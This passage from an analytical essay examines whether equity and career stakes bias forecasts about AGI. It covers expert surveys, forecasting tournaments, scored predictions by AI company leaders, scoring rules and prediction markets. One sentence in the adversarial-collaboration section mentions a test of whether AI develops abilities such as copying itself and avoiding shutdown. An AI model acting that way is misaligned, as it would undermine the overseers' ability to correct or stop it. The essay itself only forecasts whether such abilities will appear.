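In the same collection, AGI researchers tended to predict much earlier dates than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists, and 2101 among everyone else. The gap between the two groups of researchers was about five years among their most optimistic members and at least 60 years among their least optimistic.

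These medians come from very few people. AI Impacts counted 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a smaller gap in a larger survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked several groups when there would be an even chance that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, and 2050 among 29 of the most cited AI researchers.

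AI Impacts treats the gap of roughly two decades between the two groups as an upper limit on the selection effect. The effect could be much smaller, because AGI researchers may also have known more about their subject.

Later forecasts have moved toward the AGI researchers' dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. An aggregator who added 20 years to the AGI researchers' dates to remove their optimism would have made those dates later while other forecasts were getting earlier. The newer forecasts could be wrong, however, and these sources define human-level AI differently.

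### Comparing employers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose Millennium Prize forecasts opened the first section, offers the most detailed current comparison. Its first three survey rounds, in 2025, drew 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance if the groups had held identical views.

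This is evidence against a large difference between employers, but it can't rule out one as small as the laboratory experiments suggest. On the Millennium Prize question for 2030, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 10% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 in log-odds. With 76 people in each group, the difference between two groups would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a difference of 0.2 would usually go undetected on any single question.

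The industry group also includes people without large stakes. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If equity shifted those 20 members' forecasts by 0.2 and didn't affect the others, the group's average would move by about 0.05.

Murphy and colleagues checked whether the mix of respondents affected the results. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people they invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote concern about AI risk, made up 14% of the invited and 28% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to match the invitation list roughly doubled the influence of company staff and halved that of those with ties to effective altruism, but the aggregate results hardly changed.

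The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. The panel's experts gave a comparable "rapid progress" scenario a 23% chance by 2030, on average. Industry staff answered much like everyone else, so working in the industry does not seem enough to explain the chief executives' forecasts. Chief executives have far larger holdings, but they also speak in public to investors and recruits, while panelists answer a survey with prizes for accuracy. The difference may therefore come more from report stakes than from equity, or from the kind of person who starts an AI company.

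*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found one larger difference between groups. It covered 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. All the groups expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Respondents also forecast growth in the late 2040s on the assumption that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among "AI experts".

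The AI experts behind the 5.3% figure include policy specialists as well as people from the industry, and Karger and colleagues combine the two groups in most of their results. The gap appears on a distant, hypothetical question, where the evidence is weakest and where earlier experiments found that stakes had the most influence. But economists also know more than AI researchers about why new technologies take decades to affect growth. Their typical range for that period ran from 1% to 7%.

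Selection may matter more than employment in this survey. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and reported answers to some questions separately for industry and academia. The median probability that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, was 5% in both sectors. For extremely good results, it was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. They do not publish separate dates for the two sectors. They checked whether background characteristics, including sector, were linked to respondents' answers, and report that most had no significant link. People in industry were less likely to respond, and were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

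Two other differences in that survey were much larger. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest. The wording of the question mattered even more. The answers implied an even chance of human-level AI within 34 years when the survey asked for its probability by certain years, but within 17 years when it asked for the year in which the probability would reach certain levels.

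Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for all three of these surveys. It also funds work on AI risk, so it belongs in the register as a funder with a stake. The small differences between sectors don't obviously serve its interests.

### Safety researchers and the chance of catastrophe

People who work on AI safety hold sharply different views from their colleagues. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 5. The table shows the average for each group.

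| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' answers leaned toward early arrival and catastrophe, both in line with the table of expected signs. Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as expected of people with a stake in AI companies. But they were slightly less convinced that existing methods could produce AGI, the opposite of what their jobs should encourage. The sample included only about 10 safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and about 18 people from industry.

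The disagreement about catastrophe seems too large for stakes to explain most of it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. In log-odds, the two expert groups were 2.1 and 2.6 above the superforecasters, more than ten times the shift of 0.2 that the experiments support. Even if the true shift is several times larger than 0.2, something else must account for most of the gap.

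Selection is the obvious possible explanation for why people who work on AI risk are more worried about it, since those who find the danger convincing are much more likely to spend their careers on it. Field found that the experts who were least worried knew the least about the main ideas in AI safety. This could mean that knowledge leads to concern, or that only worried people read the literature.

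Müller and Bostrom's results are some evidence against the idea that optimists play down danger. People at the AGI conferences gave extremely good outcomes an average probability of 28% and existential catastrophe 24%, while the most cited researchers gave 20% and 8%. People drawn to general AI seem to expect it to matter a great deal, for better or worse, although one of the conferences was about risk.

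### Who was right about AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results. They include four questions about AI benchmarks, and AI did better than forecasters had expected on all four.

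The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened. The last column shows the experts' forecasts with 0.2 subtracted from their log-odds, as an aggregator might have done to correct for the experts' optimism about their own field.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts, corrected by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 18.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 21.4% |
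| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 38.7% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 21.4% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, but the superforecasters were much further off. An aggregator who had discarded the experts' forecasts because of their stakes would have lost most of the probability on the correct outcomes. The small correction would have done much less damage, so the harm from a mistaken correction depends heavily on its size.

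Four questions are a small sample, and these are closely related because the same improvement in language models decided them all. On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were closer than experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

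In both fields, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Optimism about their own fields could explain both results, but so could good information about AI and poor information about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

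Having no stake did not make people accurate. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the level of the third percentile.

In 2025, the superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts on the longitudinal panel in 86% of the cases where the two groups differed significantly. By spring 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than the experts on two central questions. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', as the first section noted. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that they expected AI by 2028 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

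Superforecasters had less at stake than the experts, but they raised their forecasts to the experts' level as evidence came in. This suggests that the experts were better informed in 2025 and that stakes were not the main reason for their higher forecasts. However, superforecasters can read the experts' published forecasts, so the two groups are not fully independent.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

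The longitudinal panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a prize problem by the end of 2027. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than a year before that deadline. Such a forecast can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the proof counts under the question's rules, the median forecast scores 0.81. The lowest quarter of experts, who said 3% or less, score at least 0.94, while the highest tenth, who said 44.5% or more, score 0.31 or less.

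A single surprise doesn't prove that the median was unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance do happen. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. But this error was in the same direction as the four in the tournament, and all the panel's groups, including industry staff, made it. Other errors outweighed any upward bias their stakes caused.

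A question like this one resolves as soon as AI reaches the milestone, but if AI falls short, the failure can't be counted until the deadline passes. The questions that resolve first will therefore tend to make low forecasts look bad. Another large group of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and these will be a fairer test because failures will count too. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

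### Company leaders and skeptics

Predictions by famous people have the opposite problem, because a claim that AGI will arrive by 2025 is tested decades before a claim that it is many decades away. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had passed by 2012, and all had failed. Skeptics had no comparable list of failures because most of them had never given a date.

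The table below scores dated claims from several company leaders and one prominent skeptic. Most come from a list that Murphy and colleagues compiled to contrast with their panel. They were looking for aggressive predictions, so the list is not a random sample of what these people have said. The table also includes Amodei's 2023 prediction, which the register of stakes used as an example of a public forecast.

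| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | A model might resemble a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025–2026 | Fair hit, though loosely worded |
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human | End of 2025 | Miss |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem | July 2026 | The Riemann proof does not count as a hit |
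| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI will do 90% of coding within six months | 2025 | Miss |
| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute, June 2025 | AI is very far from saying anything serious about the prize problems | None | Wrong within 17 months |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
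| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Open |

Musk's claim is the clearest miss. In April 2026, the best available model could reach 80% reliability only on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half or less. Amodei's claim about coding, which one panelist called "a fantastic dud", also missed its deadline, regardless of how much code AI has come to write since.

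Hassabis's forecast is harder to score. Besides the differences in company and problem noted in the first section, the Riemann proof came four months after the period he had named. The Clay Institute's president knew the problems well and had no obvious financial reason to play down AI, yet was badly wrong. Mathematicians may have a stake of their own in believing that their hardest problems need human insight, but it is equally possible that the president simply misjudged the evidence of June 2025.

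The leaders' two failed predictions were both sweeping claims with deadlines of about a year or less. This is consistent with a report stake, since a dramatic claim about next year attracts more attention than one about 2040, but with so few results it is also consistent with ordinary overconfidence. None of these people gave a full set of probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were badly calibrated or just unlucky. They also shouldn't be treated as a uniform group, since Hassabis's range for AGI starts a year after Altman's deadline and runs to 2035.

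### What data would isolate a stake

None of these comparisons recorded how much equity a forecaster held, or what share of their wealth it made up. A person's employer is a poor guide to their equity, as some academics own shares in AI companies and some company staff own few. Employment can also affect forecasts through the information people get at work, the colleagues they have and whatever led them to choose the job. Even an accurate record of equity would not separate these influences from one another.

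If forecasts vary as much as they did on the Millennium Prize question, a single survey would need about 1,000 people with equity and 1,000 without it to detect a shift of 0.2 in log-odds. That assumes the usual target of an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Following the same people over time would take far fewer, because each person's forecasts can be compared with their own earlier ones. If a person's forecasts in two rounds correlate at 0.9, about 200 people in each group would be enough.

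The longitudinal panel already surveys the same people every month. It could add a question about what share of their wealth is in AI companies, with ranges as answers, and repeat it whenever their job or holdings change. The most informative people would be those whose stake changes for reasons unrelated to their views. For example, conflict-of-interest rules can force people who join a government to sell their shares. If their forecasts fall after the sale compared with those of colleagues who had nothing to sell, the shares were probably affecting their forecasts. People who sell by choice are less informative, because they may sell after becoming pessimistic.

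Researchers could also ask company staff about their own employer and its competitors, much as the study of share recommendations compared banks' advice on their own clients with their advice on other banks' clients. An OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee could each predict how both companies' next models will score on a benchmark. General optimism about AI would raise both forecasts equally. A stake in one company, or inside knowledge of it, would raise only that company's forecast. Researchers could tell these two causes apart within months by comparing the forecasts with the actual scores.

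## Asking and paying for forecasts so that stakes distort them less

Aggregators who run their own surveys can keep some of the bias out of the data, usually by paying forecasters for accuracy. In the laboratory experiments, such payments mostly failed to correct motivated reasoning, because people who believe a distorted forecast have no better one to give. Payment is more useful against strategic reporting, where forecasters hold a better forecast than the one they report.

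### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

A proper scoring rule is a payment or score that is highest on average when forecasters report the probability they believe. The best-known example is the quadratic score:

1 − (x − r)²

Here r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score from the previous section. Someone who reports 70% scores 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't.

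Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p. Their expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The forecaster's report r affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals the forecaster's actual belief p and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the best report is p. A person who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.79 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

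Other reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who want as much weight as possible in a combined forecast. If the aggregator reduces each expert's weight in proportion to the absolute difference between x and r, experts do best by reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to their belief. Suppose one expert believes 49% and another 100%. Their average belief is 74.5%, but the first expert will report 0%, so the average report will be 50%. With the quadratic score, both would report honestly. Prizes for only the most accurate few are also improper, because they encourage forecasters to gamble on extreme answers.

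### Report stakes, larger payments and anonymity

Now suppose the forecaster also gains from giving a high number, perhaps because it pleases an employer. Let k be the value of moving the report from 0% to 100%, in the same units as the score. The forecaster then chooses r to maximize

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² + kr

Setting the derivative, −2(r − p) + k, to zero gives

r = p + k/2

up to a limit of 100%. If low numbers bring the reward, k is negative and the report is too low.

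k depends on how large the report stake is relative to the payment for accuracy. If the stake is worth $20 over the full range and a perfect forecast earns $50, then k is 20/50, or 0.4. The table shows how the aggregator can reduce k. The nine-tenths cut in the stake's value from anonymity is an assumption made for illustration.

| Payment for a perfect forecast | Value of the report stake | k | Report from someone who believes 20% |
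|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | 0.4 | 40% |
| $500 | $20 | 0.04 | 22% |
| $50, anonymous | $2 | 0.04 | 22% |
| $500, anonymous | $2 | 0.004 | 20.2% |

Exaggerating costs a forecaster little because the quadratic score hardly changes near the honest answer. With a $50 payment, overstating a forecast by one percentage point costs half a cent on average, and overstating it by 20 points costs $2.

Such a distortion can be large in weather forecasts. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite evidence that forecasters serving the public report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike unexpected rain. In the formula, that shift corresponds to a k of 0.4. But the formula assumes that the forecasters' reward rises evenly with the report, and it doesn't, since they inflate mainly the low probabilities.

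Payments alone can't outweigh a serious career interest. If a researcher thinks that the difference between saying 0% and 100% is worth $10,000 to their career, the maximum payment would have to be $500,000 to keep the distortion to one percentage point. Making forecasts anonymous costs much less and reduces the career stake directly.

Anonymity has to hide each person's forecast from the people that person wants to please. For a company employee, that includes the employer, and for a safety researcher it may include the foundation that pays for both the research and the survey. Removing names is not enough if the published data include job and employer and a company has only one economist. The aggregator can store forecasts and stakes under code numbers and publish results only for groups large enough that readers can't identify individuals.

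Anonymity also doesn't help with people who have already published a figure, if they reuse it as the economists in Gemmi and Valchev's study did. Asking about a new date or a differently defined event may help, since the forecaster then has no earlier answer to repeat. Anonymity also removes the fear of looking foolish, which is one reason to be careful. Private feedback on resolved questions can replace some of that pressure.

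### Why paying a shareholder can backfire

Outcome stakes cause a different problem, which Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analyzed in 1988 (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999, as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*). A forecaster who will be richer if an event happens values an extra dollar less in that case. The accuracy payment is worth more to them if the event doesn't happen, and they can increase what they would receive then by reporting a lower probability. They use the payment as insurance, as Mayraz's farmers could.

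Let u1 be the value of an extra dollar if the event happens and u0 its value if it doesn't. For payments that are small compared with the forecaster's wealth, the forecaster maximizes

p·u1[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·u0(1 − r²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p·u1(1 − r) = (1 − p)·u0·r. Writing q for the report that solves this equation,

q = p·u1 / (p·u1 + (1 − p)·u0)

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and an extra dollar is worth a third as much to them when the event happens as when it doesn't, their best report is 0.25. In log-odds, the stake adds ln(u1/u0) to the forecast, where u1 and u0 are the values of an extra dollar when the event does and doesn't happen. This shift is −1.10 in the example, and it doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes.

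Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. On that assumption, the shareholder in the example would be three times as rich if the event happened. Someone who would be only 22% richer would shift their report by −0.2, which would cancel the +0.2 taken from the laboratory experiments as a starting guess for wishful thinking.

Paying a shareholder for accuracy can therefore push their forecast in the opposite direction from wishful thinking. If an aggregator then subtracts 0.2 to correct for optimism, the forecast may end up further from the truth. The register of stakes should record what each forecaster owned and whether they expected to be paid for accuracy.

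The problem is worst for questions about human extinction. Forecasters couldn't use money after extinction, so u1 is zero and their best report is 0%, whatever they believe. A milder form of the problem could affect a whole panel, including members who own no shares. If they all expect AGI to make goods so plentiful that an extra dollar hardly matters, they all have a reason to report a lower probability of AGI than they believe.

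It is less clear how much people behave this way. Armantier and Treich tested this in *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010) with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants estimated the probability of events such as the sum of two ten-sided dice falling in a given range, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. Participants earned up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) under a quadratic scoring rule. In some sessions, they also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened.

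Participants with a bonus gave lower probabilities, mainly for likely events. Without a bonus, participants' reports matched the true probability at about 48%; they understated higher probabilities and overstated lower ones. The matching point fell to about 43% with the small bonus and 39% with the large one. In theory, the small bonus should have moved it to 25%, and the large one should have made every report too low. Participants insured themselves, but much less than the theory predicts. A shareholder with millions at stake might not think of a $100 survey payment as insurance.

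Larger payments also made reports less responsive to the true probability in this experiment. A report of 50% earns the same whatever happens, so it appeals to people who dislike risk. Around the matching point, a 10-point rise in the true probability raised reports by about 7 points with ordinary payments but by only 3 points with payments ten times as large. With imaginary payments and a flat fee, reports rose by 9 points but were noisier. The largest real payment was slightly more than a graduate's starting monthly salary, so a few hundred dollars should distort a well-paid AI researcher's answers less.

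Armantier and Treich show that when forecasters can also bet on the event, the report that serves them best may stop depending on their belief. If a winning bet returns a $3 profit for each dollar risked, people with a range of different beliefs should all report 25%. They act on their beliefs through the size of the bet and use the payment for their forecast to even out their income. In the experiment, participants who could bet did so more heavily on likely events and lowered their reports, although their reports still varied with the true probability. People who forecast AI can hedge in a similar way by buying and selling shares after answering a survey.

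### Lottery tickets and other repairs

One remedy is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets, so that a score of 0.79 gives a 79% chance of winning a fixed prize. Since a ticket can only win or lose, people who dislike risk should still try to maximize their chance of winning, which they do by reporting honestly. But this doesn't solve the shareholder's problem, since the prize is worth less to them if the event happens. The formula for q still applies, with u1 and u0 now standing for the value of the prize. Lottery tickets remove the distortion only if the outside stake also pays in tickets, which Nvidia shares don't. Armantier and Treich also cite experiments that cast doubt on whether tickets make people indifferent to risk in practice.

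*A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, proposes correcting people's answers afterwards. The researcher first asks each person about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and records how their reports differ from those probabilities. If someone reports 60% for events that have a 70% chance, the researcher reads their later answer of 60% as 70%. But Armantier and Treich found that participants' reports were less accurate when the probabilities were harder to calculate, so the correction would depend on which dice questions the researcher chose. The method also can't detect a stake in AI, because dice rolls don't affect the value of a forecaster's shares.

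An aggregator who knew u1/u0 could correct for outside stakes by subtracting ln(u1/u0) from the log-odds of the report, which would turn the shareholder's 25% back into 50%. But the aggregator rarely knows the ratio, and participants in the experiment responded to the stakes so much less than the theory predicts that a full correction would overshoot. Armantier and Treich offer no correction of their own, and they cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no method of this general kind can reliably recover beliefs when the researcher can't observe the stakes.

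Researchers who would accept noisier answers in return for less bias might do better not to pay for accuracy. This trade usually improves an aggregate, because averaging reduces noise but not shared bias. Forecasters with large stakes in the outcome should therefore probably get a flat fee and anonymity. Paying for accuracy makes more sense for people who have little stake in the outcome but may be tempted to please an audience.

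### Reciprocal scoring

To pay forecasters for accuracy on whether AGI arrives by 2045, an organizer would have to wait two decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) avoid the wait in *Reciprocal Scoring* by scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. The organizer recruits people with good track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer it well, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

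To test whether this produces accurate forecasts, the researchers asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second could win $100 for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, ordinary accuracy scoring did slightly better. The third group's worse results also show that paying a flat fee can produce less accurate forecasts than either kind of reward.

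In 2020, before running that experiment, the researchers asked two teams of experienced forecasters how many lives various pandemic policies would save in the United States. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their pooled median forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were much too low. In early August 2020 the forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of that September.

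Shared stakes could cause the same kind of failure. If every forecaster is sincerely too optimistic, each will expect the others to agree, and everyone can get the top score for the same biased answer. Forecasters who notice the bias have a reason to copy it. If someone believes the probability is 20% but expects a panel of company employees to have a median of 29%, reciprocal scoring rewards them for saying 29%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this risk but respond that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased. That is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but no one has a record of forecasting AGI.

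Choosing a different target group would help. An aggregator could score company employees against a panel of superforecasters with few AI investments, much as the experiment scored ordinary participants. However, an employee who has seen an unreleased model would have a reason to leave it out of their forecast, because the superforecasters haven't seen it. To make missing a fact less likely, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact independently, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. This works for facts that anyone could find, such as those in an obscure article, but not for trade secrets.

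Forecasters may also answer the wrong question. The longitudinal panel's "rapid progress" question uses a related method, in which panelists predict what share of the panel will say in 2030 that the scenario best matches what happened. The average answer of 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes and not quite a probability, though the survey's summary presented it as one. At least one panelist also misread the question. When Karger and colleagues surveyed their pandemic forecasters afterwards, 7 of the 19 who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

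### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question, such as whether AGI is more likely than not by 2045, and then predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The first part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its typical predicted share, so it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

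The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose those who privately think "yes" expect 50% of respondents to say "yes", while those who think "no" expect only 25% to, and both sides know this. Someone who thinks "yes" then expects half the predictions for "yes" to be 50% and half to be 25%. The geometric mean of these predictions is about 35%. If half of the respondents do say "yes", a "yes" answer scores ln(50/35), or about 0.35. The table gives the other results, calculated as if each person's expectation were certain to be right.

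| Private opinion | Expected score for answering "yes" | Expected score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| No | −0.17 | +0.10 |

Both kinds of respondent expect to do better by being honest, even though nobody will check their answers against events. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But the method is hard to explain, and Lehmann (2024), who reviews such methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

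The proof also depends on conditions that people with a stake are likely to break. One condition listed in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) is that respondents want only a high score. An employee who also wants to please the company doesn't meet this condition, so the score has to be valuable enough to outweigh that second goal, just as in the formula with k. If the whole group has convinced itself of an early date, the truth serum will elicit that opinion accurately but won't remove the bias.

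Selection causes the same problem for both methods. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers might have subjective experiences and how they thought their peers would answer. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who consider such systems likely or important. An expert who predicts these peers' answers well may just know how this group tends to think.

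Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum have a clear advantage over ordinary accuracy payments because the organizer can pay as soon as the survey closes, and the amount doesn't depend on whether the event happens. Shareholders therefore can't use the payment as insurance, and the organizer can pay forecasters even for questions about extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for such questions. It is best suited to a panel whose members have different stakes and no important secrets.

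### Putting opponents to work together

Payments do little about sincere bias, so an aggregator might hope that argument will do more. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 to follow up on its 2022 tournament. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

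The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

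Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they continued to disagree. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

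The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being in that time, and the median skeptic gave 30%. An aggregator who looked only at the 2100 question might have attributed the whole gap to the participants' stakes or temperaments, when much of it came from disagreement about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

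Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so most of the disagreement is likely to remain even with good evidence by 2030.

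The project wasn't designed to measure personal stakes. The concerned participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Some of these participants may have had careers or friendships that depended on taking the risk seriously, while superforecasters may have had reputations for caution to protect. But the groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived. The institute lists motivated reasoning as one possible reason the extensive discussion had so little effect.

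One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because people trust their peers to notice important evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to fit in. An aggregator who collected forecasts privately before and after any discussion could at least see how far each person moved toward their own side.

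## Using bets and prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market pay each other, unlike forecasters in a survey, whom the organizer pays for accuracy. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. A trader who thinks the probability is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price, and their buying pushes the price up.

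### How trades set the price

On the forecasting site Manifold, a program trades with everyone and sets prices by a fixed rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* If the program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of a "yes" share is n/(n + y). When someone spends money on "yes", the program adds one new share of each kind to its holdings for each unit of money spent, then gives the buyer enough "yes" shares to return y × n to its previous value.

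Suppose the program holds 100 shares of each kind, so the price is 50%. A trader who spends $10 gets 19.1 "yes" shares and raises the price to 54.8%. If the program held 10,000 of each, the same $10 would raise the price to only 50.05%.

The price doesn't have to equal the traders' average belief. If an extra dollar's value to each trader is inversely proportional to their wealth, the price in a competitive market settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. Charles Manski argued in 2005 that a price may reveal much less. In Manski's model, traders have equal budgets and bet everything, so a price of 30 cents means only that 30% of traders believe the probability is higher than 30% and the rest believe it is lower. Their average belief could be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Real traders rarely bet everything, so the wealth-weighted average is probably the better guide to what a price means.

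### Why other traders should correct a biased price

Suppose the founder of an AI company wants investors to see a high probability of AGI and buys contracts until the price goes from 20 to 40 cents. Anyone who still believes 20% can sell at 40 cents and expect to make 20 cents on each contract. In a survey, nobody earns anything by offsetting another person's biased answer.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a market in which traders are unsure what price a manipulator wants. The manipulator's average target has no effect on the market price, because the other traders allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate, because it raises the profit from being well informed, which leads more people to do research.

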